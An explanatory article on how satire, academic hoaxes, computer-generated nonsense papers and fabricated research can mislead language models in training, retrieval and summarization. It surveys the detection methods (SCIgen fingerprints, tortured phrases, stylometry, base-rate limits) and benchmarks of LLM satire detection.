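# Satire, hoaxes and fabricated science as hazards for language model training and summarization

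## What counts as satire, a hoax or fabricated science, and how does a language model come to read it?

Language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting it, one small piece at a time. They learn to do this from enormous collections of writing, most of it from the open web. The web contains a good deal that readers should not take at face value, including spoof news, hoaxes, research papers assembled by a program, and papers about experiments that nobody ran. A chatbot built on such a model can also encounter this material later, when it searches the web for an answer or when a user asks it to summarise a document. It may not recognise the material for what it is, and may repeat it as fact.

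### Kinds of unreliable text

We can sort most of these texts by whether the author wants readers to believe them and whether a reader could tell from the text alone that they are false. Media researchers have sorted false news similarly. *Defining "Fake News"* (Tandoc, Lim and Ling, 2017) reviewed 34 academic articles that used the term and classified its meanings by how far a text relies on facts and how far its author means to deceive. *Disinformation Detection* (2019), a review of automatic methods, follows an older scheme by Rubin, Chen and Conroy that separates fabrication, hoax and satire mainly by intent. Both schemes deal with news, so research papers need further categories.

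| Kind | Definition | Does the author want belief? | Does the text show that it is false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satire | Text that states falsehoods for comic or critical effect, whose author expects the reader to notice | No | Usually, through tone and absurdity |
| Hoax | A falsehood that its author presents as true in order to deceive, and sometimes reveals later | Yes, at least for a while | Sometimes, to a reader who knows the subject |
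| Nonsense paper | A text in the form of a research paper whose sentences have no coherent meaning, often the output of a program | Someone wants it to pass as research | Yes, to almost anyone who reads it |
| Fabricated paper | A readable research paper with invented data, authors or subject | Yes | Often not, unless the method contains errors |
| Retracted paper | A published paper that the journal has formally withdrawn | Usually | Often not, and it may not be false |

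The Onion, an American site that publishes invented news, is the standard example of satire. (Tandoc and colleagues would call it parody because its stories are entirely fictional, but "satire" here covers both.) In 2012, the People's Daily in China ran a 55-page photo spread on the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un after an Onion story named him the sexiest man alive. The Onion had not meant to fool a newspaper. Its humor depends on readers knowing that the stories are invented, and the People's Daily did not realize this one was.

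The best-known academic hoax was meant to fool its first readers. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published an article on quantum gravity in *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies, and then announced that it was a parody. Sokal explained in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies* (1996) that he wanted to see whether the journal would print nonsense that sounded good and suited its editors' politics. The article called physical reality a social and linguistic construct, and it linked the mathematical axiom of equality, which only defines when two sets are identical, to feminist politics. Sokal wrote it so that any competent physicist or mathematics student would see the joke, but the editors consulted neither. Checking the references would not have exposed the hoax, because every cited work was real and every quotation accurate. The confession appeared in a different magazine,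 so someone who found the original article by itself could have judged it only by its content. Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996) describes how the confession set off a great deal of argument about jargon and the propriety of hoaxes.

Sokal's experiment tested a single journal and, as he admitted, had no controls. The journalist John Bohannon later ran a much larger test, described in Science's *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013). He used a program to fill in a template (molecule X from lichen species Y inhibits the growth of cancer cell Z), which produced 304 versions of a fabricated paper with invented African authors and institutes, and he sent each version to a different open-access journal. The sentences made sense, but the experiments lacked proper controls. The treated cells received a large amount of ethanol, which kills cells, and the control cells did not. In a second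 experiment, on the effects of radiation, the control cells received no radiation.

By the time *Science* went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it; the other 49 were defunct or still reviewing it. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments on any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway. Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) called the lack of quality control at these journals appalling. Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals, so the test does not show that open access was to blame. One of the biologists he consulted strongly suspected that subscription journals would have done no better. Bohannon's paper was both a hoax and a fabrication, and he withdrew it wherever a journal accepted it, which people who invent data to advance a career have no reason to do.

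Nonsense papers began partly as hoaxes too. Programs such as SCIgen let pranksters embarrass careless publishers. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) points out that some academics then started using the same programs to pad their publication lists, and cites an estimate of 4.29 such papers per million.

Retraction is a different kind of category because it describes what a journal did, not whether the paper was wrong. Cabanac and colleagues mention two articles that the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* retracted for duplicated text, which can still be accurate. A chatbot that treated every retracted claim as false would therefore make mistakes. Also, a copy of a paper saved before the retraction doesn't show that the paper was retracted.

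### What training rewards

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, it reads a huge text collection and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The developer's software then compares these guesses with the token that actually follows. Lecture notes from MIT give the standard measure of error, the loss, for a document $x$ made of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$:

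$$L(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\Big[-\sum_i \log \hat p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat p$ is the model's estimate of it. Suppose the model is predicting the last word of "Kim Jong Un is the sexiest man alive" in a training document. The penalty for the token "alive" is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01 (using natural logarithms). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and the arithmetic would be the same for a sentence from an encyclopedia. The notes divide statements into valid and erroneous ones, but neither set appears in the formula. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) also explains that no statement in the training text comes with a label of true or false. The research paper behind the post, which has the same title, argues that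 a model would make factual errors even if its training text contained none, and that realistic text should make the problem worse.

A model can still learn something about truth, because whether a text is truthful can help predict what it says next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a toy setting in which each training example contains two statements that tend to be reliable or unreliable together. A model that uses the first statement to infer which kind of example it has been given can predict the second better, which lowers its loss. Real text has some of this structure. For example, a page that contains one Onion joke generally contains others.

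How far this goes probably depends on the kind of falsehood. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give 50% of its probability to the correct solution and 50% to all the wrong ones combined. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) gave the correct solution 59.0%. When one false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the models showed no preference for the truth. They gave the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size in the main experiment, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

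The results were similar for Wikipedia paragraphs in which a script had replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models favoured the true version in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, roughly what guessing would give. Repetition also mattered. The model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the mathematics solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% of the solutions did.

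A hoax that many pages repeat in the same form resembles the consistent rule more than random error, but this is only an analogy. Krestnikov found that one single-rule corruption of a different design lost out to the correct answers, for reasons he could not establish. He makes no claims about production models.

### Three routes into a model

**Training data.** Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers publish the data for every stage of training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and was followed by shorter stages on selected material and long documents. The developers then finetune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as examples of good replies to users. They also reward it for answers that a program can check,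 as in mathematics and code, so correctness enters the process late and mostly where checking is easy. All the training after the base model comes to 45 billion tokens by the figures in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which is less than 1% of the pretraining.

Satire and fake science can enter a model's training data through web pages and scientific PDFs, which make up about 76% and 13.6% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, according to the breakdown in *SwaFlow* (2026). English Wikipedia makes up 0.04%.

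Many chatbots can search the web when a user asks something, which is called retrieval. The system fetches pages and places them in the model's input next to the question. The model itself doesn't change, and the next user may get different pages.

**A document from the user.** A user uploads a paper and asks what it found. The text again enters the model's input, but this time the user chose it, and the model may have no other source to compare it with.

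These routes need different evidence, because the same answer can come from any of them. If a chatbot describes an invented disease such as bixonimania as real, the answer alone does not show whether the model learned about the disease in training or from a web page or document it had just read. For retrieval, an investigator can check which pages the system fetched, and should record the date because both the web and the search tool change. The test for a user's document is simpler. The investigator supplies a text with a known flaw and checks whether the reply mentions it.

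A text's influence on a model's answers is hard to trace when the text comes from the training data. Most companies do not publish that data, and it is difficult to tell from the outside whether a model was trained on a particular text. Researchers build benchmarks for this problem, including *OLMo-Detect* (2026). Even if a text was in the data, it may not have caused a given answer. To show that it did, researchers have to train one model with the text and a comparable one without it. They can do this with small or open models, but the result may not carry over to a commercial chatbot that has had far more training.

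### Cues that plain text loses

People rarely judge a text by its sentences alone. They also notice the site's name, the date (particularly 1 April), the author, the acknowledgements and whether the content is absurd, and not all of these cues reach a language model.

In standard pretraining, as *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) describes it, the only thing placed before a document is a marker for its beginning, so the model usually isn't shown which site the document came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, observe that people adjust to the source of what they read, while a model in training gets a biography of Apple's Tim Cook and a meme announcing that "Tim doesn't cook anymore" as equivalent samples. They tried putting the site's address in front of each document for the first 90% of training. Their model, with 1.6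 billion parameters, then matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. After training, it scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when a trivia site's address came before the questions, and 53.6% when the address was that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. They ran each training set-up only once, but a model does seem able to use the site name as a cue when it has it.

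Software that turns web pages into training text can also remove the labels that mark a page as satire, such as a menu entry reading "Humor" or a disclaimer at the foot of the page. It strips out navigation bars, hidden elements and visual styling, as Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, and *AICC* (2025) adds sidebars and footers to the list. Some satire offers few other clues. Tandoc and colleagues note that only grandiose claims, such as a readership of 4.3 trillion, hint that The Onion is not a mainstream news source. The choice of software also affects which pages are kept. When Li and colleagues applied the same filters to the output of three common extraction tools, 61% of the surviving pages came through with only one of the three.

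Converting a PDF to text can also remove the lines at the top and bottom of a page, where a journal often prints its name and the year. A PDF stores single characters and their positions on the page, so a program has to rebuild the running text. Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues (2025) point out in *olmOCR* that models depend on such conversions both in training and when a user supplies a document. The pipeline in *Institutional Books* (2026) removed about 272.6 million such lines from a book collection, affecting 77.3% of the volumes. One widely used test of PDF conversion gives tools higher scores for leaving these lines out, although the tool in *LightOnOCR* (2026) is designed to keep them.

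Author names, dates and acknowledgements are mostly in the text itself, so they survive conversion unless the system passes on only part of the document. They help only a reader who can check them. "Ocorrafoo Cobange, Wassee Institute of Medicine", one of Bohannon's inventions, survives conversion, but a reader has to search to discover that neither the man nor the institute exists.

Absurd content is the clue most likely to survive in a text-only copy, as long as it is in words. The most obvious flaw in Bohannon's paper was that its first graph contradicted the caption. According to the caption, the drug's effect grew with the dose, but the plotted data showed the same modest effect at every concentration. A text-only copy keeps the caption and drops the graph, so a model reading it would have to detect the other mistake, the missing ethanol in the control group, from the description of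 the methods.

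## How are nonsense papers found in the scientific literature?

Papers written by a simple program are the easiest fakes to find, because the program repeats some wording in every paper. The best-known such program is SCIgen, which Jeremy Stribling and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released in 2005 to expose bogus conferences and journals.

### How SCIgen builds a paper

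SCIgen uses a context-free grammar, a list of rules for replacing placeholders with words or with further placeholders. "Context-free" means a rule works the same way whatever surrounds the placeholder. If a rule has several possible replacements, the program picks one at random. Here is a toy version with four rules. The fixed words in the first rule come from SCIgen, and the rest is made up.

```
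SENTENCE  → The many discontinuities in the graphs point to
            FINDING introduced with our hardware upgrades.
FINDING   → ADJECTIVE NOUN
ADJECTIVE → muted | duplicated | exaggerated
NOUN      → bandwidth | throughput | popularity | response time
```

If the program picks "muted" and "bandwidth", it prints "The many discontinuities in the graphs point to muted bandwidth introduced with our hardware upgrades." The four rules can produce 12 such sentences, all grammatical, but no rule checks whether the graphs have any discontinuities or what the previous sentence was about. SCIgen's full grammar is much larger, and the program also adds random graphs and references. *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text* (Lavoie and Krishnamoorthy, 2010) found the results practically indistinguishable from human papers until someone who knows the field tries to understand them.

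In 2005 Stribling and his colleagues submitted a SCIgen paper titled "Rooter" to WMSCI, a large computing conference. The organisers accepted it as a non-reviewed paper, so the acceptance is better evidence about the conference's standards than about whether "Rooter" could fool a referee. They withdrew the acceptance after the hoax became public.

Other people submitted SCIgen papers in earnest, and in 2014 publishers withdrew more than 120 of them. Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, had built a website that checks papers for SCIgen's characteristic vocabulary. "The papers are quite easy to spot," he told *Nature*.

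### Searching for the fixed words

In the toy grammar, the adjective and noun change from one run to the next, but the words around them do not. A search for papers that contain both "the many discontinuities in the graphs point to" and "introduced with our hardware upgrades" will find this sentence whatever SCIgen put between them. Researchers call such a query a fingerprint. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* lists 257 fingerprints for SCIgen. Some come from jokes the programmers planted. One that includes "four years of hard work were wasted on this project" retrieved 68 papers.

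Cabanac and Labbé (2021) used this method in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* and found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. They estimated a prevalence of 4.29 per million papers across all fields and 75 per million in computing. About 84% of the detector's hits were correct. Publishers had formally retracted 12 of the 243 papers and silently removed another 34, which left 197 on their websites with no warning. Cabanac (2022) reports in *Decontamination of the scientific literature* that several publishers retracted their SCIgen papers within months of hearing about them. He also notes that only one SCIgen paper was found on arXiv, a preprint server that screens submissions automatically.

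### Comparing vocabularies

A fingerprint search requires someone to have studied the generator's grammar first. Comparing the word counts of whole texts does not. For two texts $A$ and $B$ of equal length, the usual measure is

$$d(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{w} |F_A(w) - F_B(w)|}{N_A + N_B}$$

where $F_A(w)$ is the number of times word $w$ appears in $A$, and $N_A$ is the number of words in $A$. "The cache is fast" and "the cache is slow" differ in two words out of eight, so their distance is 0.25. "Man bites dog" and "dog bites man" have a distance of 0, because the measure ignores word order.

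SCIgen papers share a limited stock of words, so they tend to be similar to one another. *Measuring Global Similarity between Texts* (Fahrenberg, Biondi and colleagues, 2014) compared the texts of 42 genuine computer science papers and eight from SCIgen. The distance between any two fakes was at most 0.38, while a fake and a genuine paper were at least 0.44 apart. Two genuine papers could be as much as 0.55 apart, so a paper that is unusually far from the rest is not necessarily fake. The method sorts papers into clusters, and a person still has to look at a cluster to see what it contains.

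Comparing longer runs of words as well made the separation clearer. In a second test, with 97 genuine papers and 50 from each of two generators, one clustering method put the three groups in separate clusters and another gave unclear results. Even the better method set apart two genuine papers whose text had come out of the PDF conversion as strings like "AOUOO OO AOO".

Lavoie and Krishnamoorthy instead used the fact that real papers stick to a subject. Their program measured how often words from the title and abstract recur in the body, how much a paper relies on its ten most common words, and whether words from the reference list appear in the text. In a test, it caught all 100 SCIgen papers and wrongly flagged 2 of 100 papers written by people. One of those two was a number theory paper by Peter Scholze, who later won the Fields Medal. It had a very short abstract and many formulas. Lavoie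 and Krishnamoorthy point out that a generator could easily beat these measures by reusing words it had already chosen.

### Tortured phrases

In 2021 Cabanac and colleagues described nonsense produced by rewriting existing papers. They had noticed published articles in which strange phrases replaced well-known technical terms, and they called these replacements "tortured phrases".

| Tortured phrase | Established term |
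|---|---|
| counterfeit consciousness | artificial intelligence |
| irregular timberland | random forest (a machine learning method) |
| innocent Bayes | naïve Bayes (a statistical method) |
| flag to clamor | signal to noise |
| haze figuring | cloud computing |
| amino corrosive | amino acid |
| bosom peril | breast cancer |

Someone probably copies text from a published paper into a paraphrasing tool, often called a spinner, which replaces many of the words with synonyms. Plagiarism software then no longer finds matching text. But a term like "random forest" has a fixed meaning as a whole, and replacing its words one at a time destroys that meaning. Cabanac and colleagues put the correct terms from their list into a free tool called Spinbot and got the tortured versions back. Spinbot also turned "The road to hell is paved with good intentions" into "The way to damnation is cleared with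 sincere goals."

Abbreviations can also be expanded wrongly. One article, which had apparently rewritten the abstract of a paper on neural networks, expanded CNN (convolutional neural network) as "Cable News Network". Poor English does not explain such errors. Besançon (2025), in *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"*, argues that researchers who are not native English speakers still tend to know the standard terms of their field. Odd terms can have other origins, though, and "vegetative electron microscopy" probably began as a scanning error.

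Finding tortured phrases that nobody has listed yet is harder. Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024), in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, hid words in a text one at a time and had a language model trained on scientific papers estimate how likely each original word was. An improbable word suggests a tortured phrase. The best version caught 87% of the tortured phrases, but only 61% of the phrases it flagged were tortured. It missed "convoluted neural system" and wrongly flagged "brain tumor", so experts still have to check its flags.

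### How many papers have been found

The Problematic Paper Screener, a public website run by Cabanac, searches about 130 million articles for fingerprints of all these kinds. It had flagged 1,823 papers for tortured phrases by October 2021 and, according to Martel and colleagues, 11,945 by October 2023. *Tortured Phrases as a Sign of Possible Misconduct in Proceedings* (Swart, Fraisier-Vannier and Cabanac, 2025) gives the latest overall count, 20,066 articles published between 2005 and 2024 by 344 publishers. SCIgen papers are far fewer, at just over 280 according to The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* (2025).

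Much of the increase comes from better searching. Cabanac and colleagues began with a query of 30 tortured phrases in May 2021, and by 2025 the list had more than 7,000. The total is about 150 per million articles in the database, which is probably too low because the Screener can only find phrases that someone has reported. For example, *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) read a sample of 101 papers from one branch of software research and found two with tortured phrases, which implies a prevalence between 0.2% and 7% in that branch. The Screener found only nine more among all 7,375 papers from the audit's initial search.

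New cases continue to appear. Swart and colleagues found nonsensical text in 260 of the 324 papers from a January 2024 conference in Ethiopia, with an average of 11 tortured phrases each. By February 2025 the publisher, IEEE, had attached a formal warning to 15 of them. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (October 2026) reported that IOP Publishing had retracted nearly 100 conference papers, including one that described "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes", presumably smart grids and smart homes.

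### Why rare fakes are hard to screen for

Suppose a detector catches 99% of computer-generated papers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of genuine ones. This sounds excellent, but at 4.29 generated papers per million, most of its flags will be wrong. In a million papers it will catch about 4 of the generated ones and also flag about 1,000 genuine ones. In general, if $p$ is the share of papers that are generated, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of genuine papers that it wrongly flags, then

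$$P(\text{generated} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)} = \frac{0.99 \times 0.00000429}{0.99 \times 0.00000429 + 0.001 \times 0.99999571} \approx 0.004$$

So only about 0.4% of the flags are right. This base-rate problem is less severe where fakes are more common. In computing, where an estimated 75 papers per million are fake, about 7% of the flags would be right. At the 2% false-flag rate that Lavoie and Krishnamoorthy measured, a million papers would produce about 20,000 false flags. Catching more of the fakes would hardly help, because there are so few. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 235,000 genuine papers.

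Searches for exact fingerprints raise few false flags because a researcher is very unlikely to write both halves of a SCIgen sentence by chance. Cabanac and Labbé found 243 nonsense papers at a rate of 4.29 per million, which implies that they searched roughly 57 million papers. Their precision of 84% implies about 48 wrong hits, or less than one per million papers searched. However, the search misses papers from any generator whose phrases are not on the list.

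Tortured phrases are less distinctive, and some are ordinary English in another field. For example, "neural organization" is a tortured version of "neural network" but also a normal expression in brain research. The fingerprint retrieves 14,791 papers. The Screener therefore combines clues. Swart and colleagues counted an article only if it had at least five tortured phrases or a person had judged it problematic.

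People can also recognise when a tortured phrase is used innocently. Besançon expected the Screener to flag his own essay, which quotes many such phrases, and trusted that a human check would clear it. Volunteers post their findings on PubPeer, a site for commenting on published papers. Checking takes time, and in 2021 about 1,400 articles with three or more tortured phrases were waiting to be checked.

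Exact matching also makes mistakes. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues compared the Screener with a new program that searches the text of articles directly. The first 200 results they checked included 48 false positives, caused by how the database indexes and searches text, and 52 false negatives, partly because the new program skipped figures, tables and references.

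### Fraud in normal prose

A fabricated paper may contain no nonsense, so researchers have looked for subtler differences in style. Markowitz (2026), in *Retractions Revisited*, compared 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 unretracted papers from the same journals and years. Nearly all were also matched by topic, and most were biomedical. He tested whether fraudulent authors write more obscurely, using an index that rises with jargon, abstract language and causal words such as "because", and falls with positive words and readability.

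The fraudulent papers did score higher on average, but only by 0.27 standard deviations. If we took one fraudulent and one genuine paper at random, the fraudulent one would have the higher score about 58% of the time (assuming the scores follow a bell curve). The fraudulent papers were easier to read, which lowered their score on one part of the index. They also had fewer adjectives, which statistically accounted for 86% of the difference in the index. Markowitz attributes this to people having fewer details to describe when they report experiments that did not happen. That is plausible, but the share of adjectives is a crude measure of detail.

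He then tested how well a computer could sort the papers, where guessing would be right half the time. The five measures in the index gave an accuracy of 60.7%, a set of more than 100 language measures gave 71.6%, and a model using individual words and word pairs gave 75.6%. These methods can show that fraudulent papers differ from genuine ones as a group, but they are far too inaccurate to identify a particular paper as fraudulent, and Markowitz agrees. The model with more than 100 measures caught 75% of the fraudulent papers and wrongly flagged 32% of the genuine ones. If 1% of the papers in a journal were fraudulent, only about 2% of the papers it flagged would be fraudulent. Any such study is also limited because it includes only detected frauds, and a few of its "genuine" papers may be fraudulent too.

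A much larger screening effort looked for papers from paper mills, companies that sell fake papers to researchers. Scancar and colleagues ran a classifier over 2,647,471 cancer papers for a 2026 *BMJ* study. It flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%, and had an accuracy of 91%, according to the figures quoted in *The Universal Law of Academic Capital* (2026). On these figures alone, the base-rate problem could explain nearly all the flags, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 9% of genuine papers would flag about 238,000 even if none were fake.

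The figures for individual countries make this unlikely. The classifier flagged only 2% of papers from the United States, so its false-flag rate for those papers cannot be much above 2%. If the same rate applied everywhere, about 53,000 of the flags would be wrong. But the rate may differ between countries. The classifier flagged 36% of papers from China, and we cannot tell from these totals how many of those are fakes and how many are genuine papers written in a similar style. A flag is therefore only a reason to examine a paper more closely.

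### Fluent machine-written papers

Most of the older detection methods miss papers written by a modern chatbot. A chatbot composes new sentences each time, so there is no fixed template to search for. It stays on topic, so measures like Lavoie and Krishnamoorthy's don't catch it. It also normally keeps "random forest" as a single term when paraphrasing.

The traces of chatbot use left in published papers are mostly the result of carelessness. Besançon lists phrases that authors have copied into papers along with a chatbot's answer, such as "regenerate response", the label of a button in ChatGPT. In *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, Haider and colleagues (2024) searched that search engine for similar phrases, including "as of my last knowledge update". They identified 139 papers with undisclosed and potentially deceptive use of a chatbot, about two-thirds of the papers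 they retrieved. Of the 139, 57% dealt with health, the environment or computing, and many had copies on several websites. The study shows that such papers circulate but not how common they are, because the search misses any paper whose author deleted the telltale sentence.

Software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text has not solved the problem of finding nonsense papers. Cabanac and colleagues tried a detector built for GPT-2, an early language model, on 389 suspect abstracts from the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. Of these, 81% scored above 0.9 out of 1, compared with 3% of about 139,000 abstracts from the same publisher. But 36% of a small set of Chinese abstracts that the researchers had put through Google Translate also scored above 0.9, while a garbled passage about football robots scored only 0.015. Detectors have changed since then, but many researchers use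 chatbots to improve their English, as Besançon points out, so proof that a machine wrote the sentences would not show that anyone invented the data. Counting words that became more common after ChatGPT's release can reveal machine writing across many papers from a journal, but it cannot show which authors used it dishonestly.

Checking the facts in a paper avoids this difficulty. Labbé and the cancer researcher Jennifer Byrne built a program called Seek&Blastn that extracts DNA sequences from papers and checks whether each one targets the gene the authors name. Unlike a language model asked to judge a paper, it compares the claim with an outside record. Cabanac reports that the team checked 13,700 sequences in 3,400 papers from two cancer journals this way and found errors in 21% of the papers. A wrong sequence may be an honest mistake, but it still invalidates the experiment built on it,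 however well the paper is written.

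## Can language models tell satire from news?

Satirical news is usually fluent and looks like real reporting. It lacks the garbled wording that gives away many nonsense papers, so a reader has to judge the story itself. *Make Satire Boring Again* (Ozturk, Cekinel and Karagoz, 2024) gives an example from Zaytung, a Turkish satirical site, in which NASA suspends its Mars programme because the first photos from the Perseverance rover got 2 million likes on Instagram instead of the expected 10 million. To understand it, a reader needs to know that the rover really did land on Mars, notice that no space agency would stop a mission over likes, and infer that the author is mocking social media and doesn't expect to be believed.

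The author's intent can be hard to infer once the jokes are gone. Ozturk and colleagues asked ChatGPT to remove the satire from a satirical article about NASA. It dropped a comparison with a Cardi B selfie and a question about whether Mars is photogenic, but kept the claim that NASA had paused the programme because of low engagement, so the result reads like ordinary false news. The researchers produced 200 such rewrites using two prompts, and judged that 29 could pass as real news to a reader who knew little about Turkish politics.

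*A Multi-Modal Method for Satire Detection* gives examples of what goes wrong when a model lacks one of these abilities.

The model in *A Multi-Modal Method for Satire Detection using Textual and Visual Cues* (2020) classified articles by their headline and picture. It labeled a real Politico headline, "Tammy Duckworth bursts into VP contention", as satire, perhaps because of the literal meaning of "bursts". It labeled "Bernie Sanders Welcomed As Newest Member Of Alt-Right After Joe Rogan Endorsement", from the satirical Babylon Bee, as news. To get that joke, a reader has to know that Sanders is a left-wing senator. The model also mistook a bizarre but true New York Post story for satire.

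### A benchmark of single sentences

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, October 2026) tested much stronger models on Romanian sentences with some words translated into English, German, French or Italian, as bilingual speakers sometimes mix languages. The models had to label each sentence "satire" or "factual".

The sentences came from Romanian satirical and ordinary news sites, and people had labelled each one. Generic tags replaced the names of people, places and organisations. For the most carefully checked part of the benchmark, Smădu and colleagues took 50 sentences, generated mixed versions of them by computer, and had annotators remove the unnatural ones, which left 391 items. Random guessing would get 50% of them right, and always giving the more common label would get 55.8%.

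| Model | Accuracy with a prompt alone | Accuracy after finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.4% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5 | 61.2% | not finetuned |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60.1% | not finetuned |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4% | not finetuned |
| GPT-6 Sol | 56.7% | not finetuned |

Mixing languages explains little of why these scores are low. On 2,073 ordinary Romanian sentences, Gemma 4 31B (an open model from Google) scored 70.2% and GPT-5 mini scored 71.9%. Both scored about two points lower on the mixed-language versions.

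The lack of context is probably a bigger problem. One satirical sentence, about an excavator falling into magma, is easy enough to recognize. Another satirical sentence consists of a name tag and the word "contemplative", while "Everything made of wood, Norwegian quality" is factual. Probably no one could classify the last two without the articles they came from, which may be why GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.

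The differences between the prompted models may also be due to chance. The 391 items are variants of only 50 sentences, and if a model tends to get all the variants of a sentence right or all of them wrong, the margin of error is up to about 14 percentage points. On the 50 original sentences, no model scored above 74%, which is the score for always giving the most common label (37 of 50).

The benefit of finetuning is better established. On the full test set of about 100,000 sentences, it raised Gemma 4 31B's score from 68.1% to 78.0%, while asking the model to reason step by step did not help. Finetuning probably helped because the training examples taught the model how these annotators distinguished satire from news, which a short prompt can't do. Before finetuning, some models labeled far too many sentences as satire. The older Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave that label to 76.3% of the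 factual Romanian sentences. However, the training and test sentences came from the same collection, so the gain might be smaller on satire from another site.

Earlier chatbots were worse. Abdalla, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Multilingual and Bilingual Models for Satirical News Detection*, tested two of them on Arabic and English articles. LLaMA-2-chat had F1 scores of up to 73%, which sounds respectable. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the model's "satire" labels that are right, with recall $R$, the share of the satire that it finds:

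$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In one English collection, 57% of the articles were satire. LLaMA-2-chat labelled nearly every article satire, which gave it a precision of 56.9%, a recall of 99.8% and an F1 of 72.5% even though it hardly distinguished satire from news. When the prompt told Jais-chat, a model built for Arabic and English, to analyse the article first, its F1 on one Arabic collection rose from 59.2% to 80.0%, but its accuracy on the two English collections was still only about 62%.

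### Recognising the website

Hand labelling is slow, so many researchers have labelled every article from a satirical site as satire. A classifier trained this way can do well by learning to recognise the site.

*Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning* (Stöckl, 2018) tested satire detection on about 64,000 German-language articles. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs reached an F1 of 96.9% when the same publishers appeared in training and testing. The same method identified an article's publisher 98.4% of the time, even though Stöckl had removed author names and publishers' marks. When he left one satirical site and one newspaper out of training and tested the classifier on those two, F1 fell to 76.3%. Accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 75% for labelling every article real, so the classifier had learned something about satire as well as about publishers.

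*Adversarial Training for Satire Detection* (2019) gives an example of such a shortcut. Der Postillon, a German satirical site, opens its stories with "dpo", a parody of the news agency dpa. In one article about a series of murders, an ordinary classifier put most of its weight on "dpo". The researchers then trained a second version with a penalty for internal features that revealed the publisher. This version ignored "dpo" and gave weight to "series of murders" instead. Its F1 for satire was 66.0%, compared with 66.5% for the ordinary classifier, so a classifier can detect satire about as well without much of the information about the publisher.

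The drop can be much larger when the language changes too. Ozturk and colleagues trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, on 200 satirical articles from Zaytung and 200 articles from a Turkish news agency. It scored 97.8% on other articles from these two sources, but only 52.5% on English headlines from The Onion and HuffPost. Some of this drop must come from the change of language and from having only headlines to read. But after ChatGPT rewrote half of the satirical training articles in a plainer style, a model trained on the new set scored 63.4% on the English headlines and only about one point lower than before on the Turkish articles. So the original model seems to have relied partly on Zaytung's style.

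### Remembering the headline

A large language model may have another shortcut if the test articles were in its pretraining data. In the same experiment, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 67.3% on the Turkish articles but 71.0% on the English headlines, far above XLM-RoBERTa. Ozturk and colleagues suggest that the headlines may have been in Llama's pretraining data. This would help if, for instance, a headline had appeared there next to The Onion's name. But Llama is also better at English than at Turkish, which could produce the same pattern.

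The obvious remedy is to test a model on satire published after its training data ends, but none of the studies above did this with a current model. Removing names, as in the Romanian benchmark, makes an article harder to recall but also hides which real person or event the joke is about. *WISE* (2025) still described satire detection with transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, as an open problem.

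### Suspicion of true stories

A model that is quick to suspect a joke or a fake will also reject true stories. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, measured this with real articles, asking four models whether each one was real or fake. The models had no web search. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of 1,421 entertainment stories fake, compared with 7.4% of 379 stories about politics, crime and similar subjects. The figures for GPT-5.2 were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such mistakes and showed no clear difference between the two kinds of news. (A low false-alarm rate is only good if the model also catches fakes. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught about half of the fake entertainment stories.)

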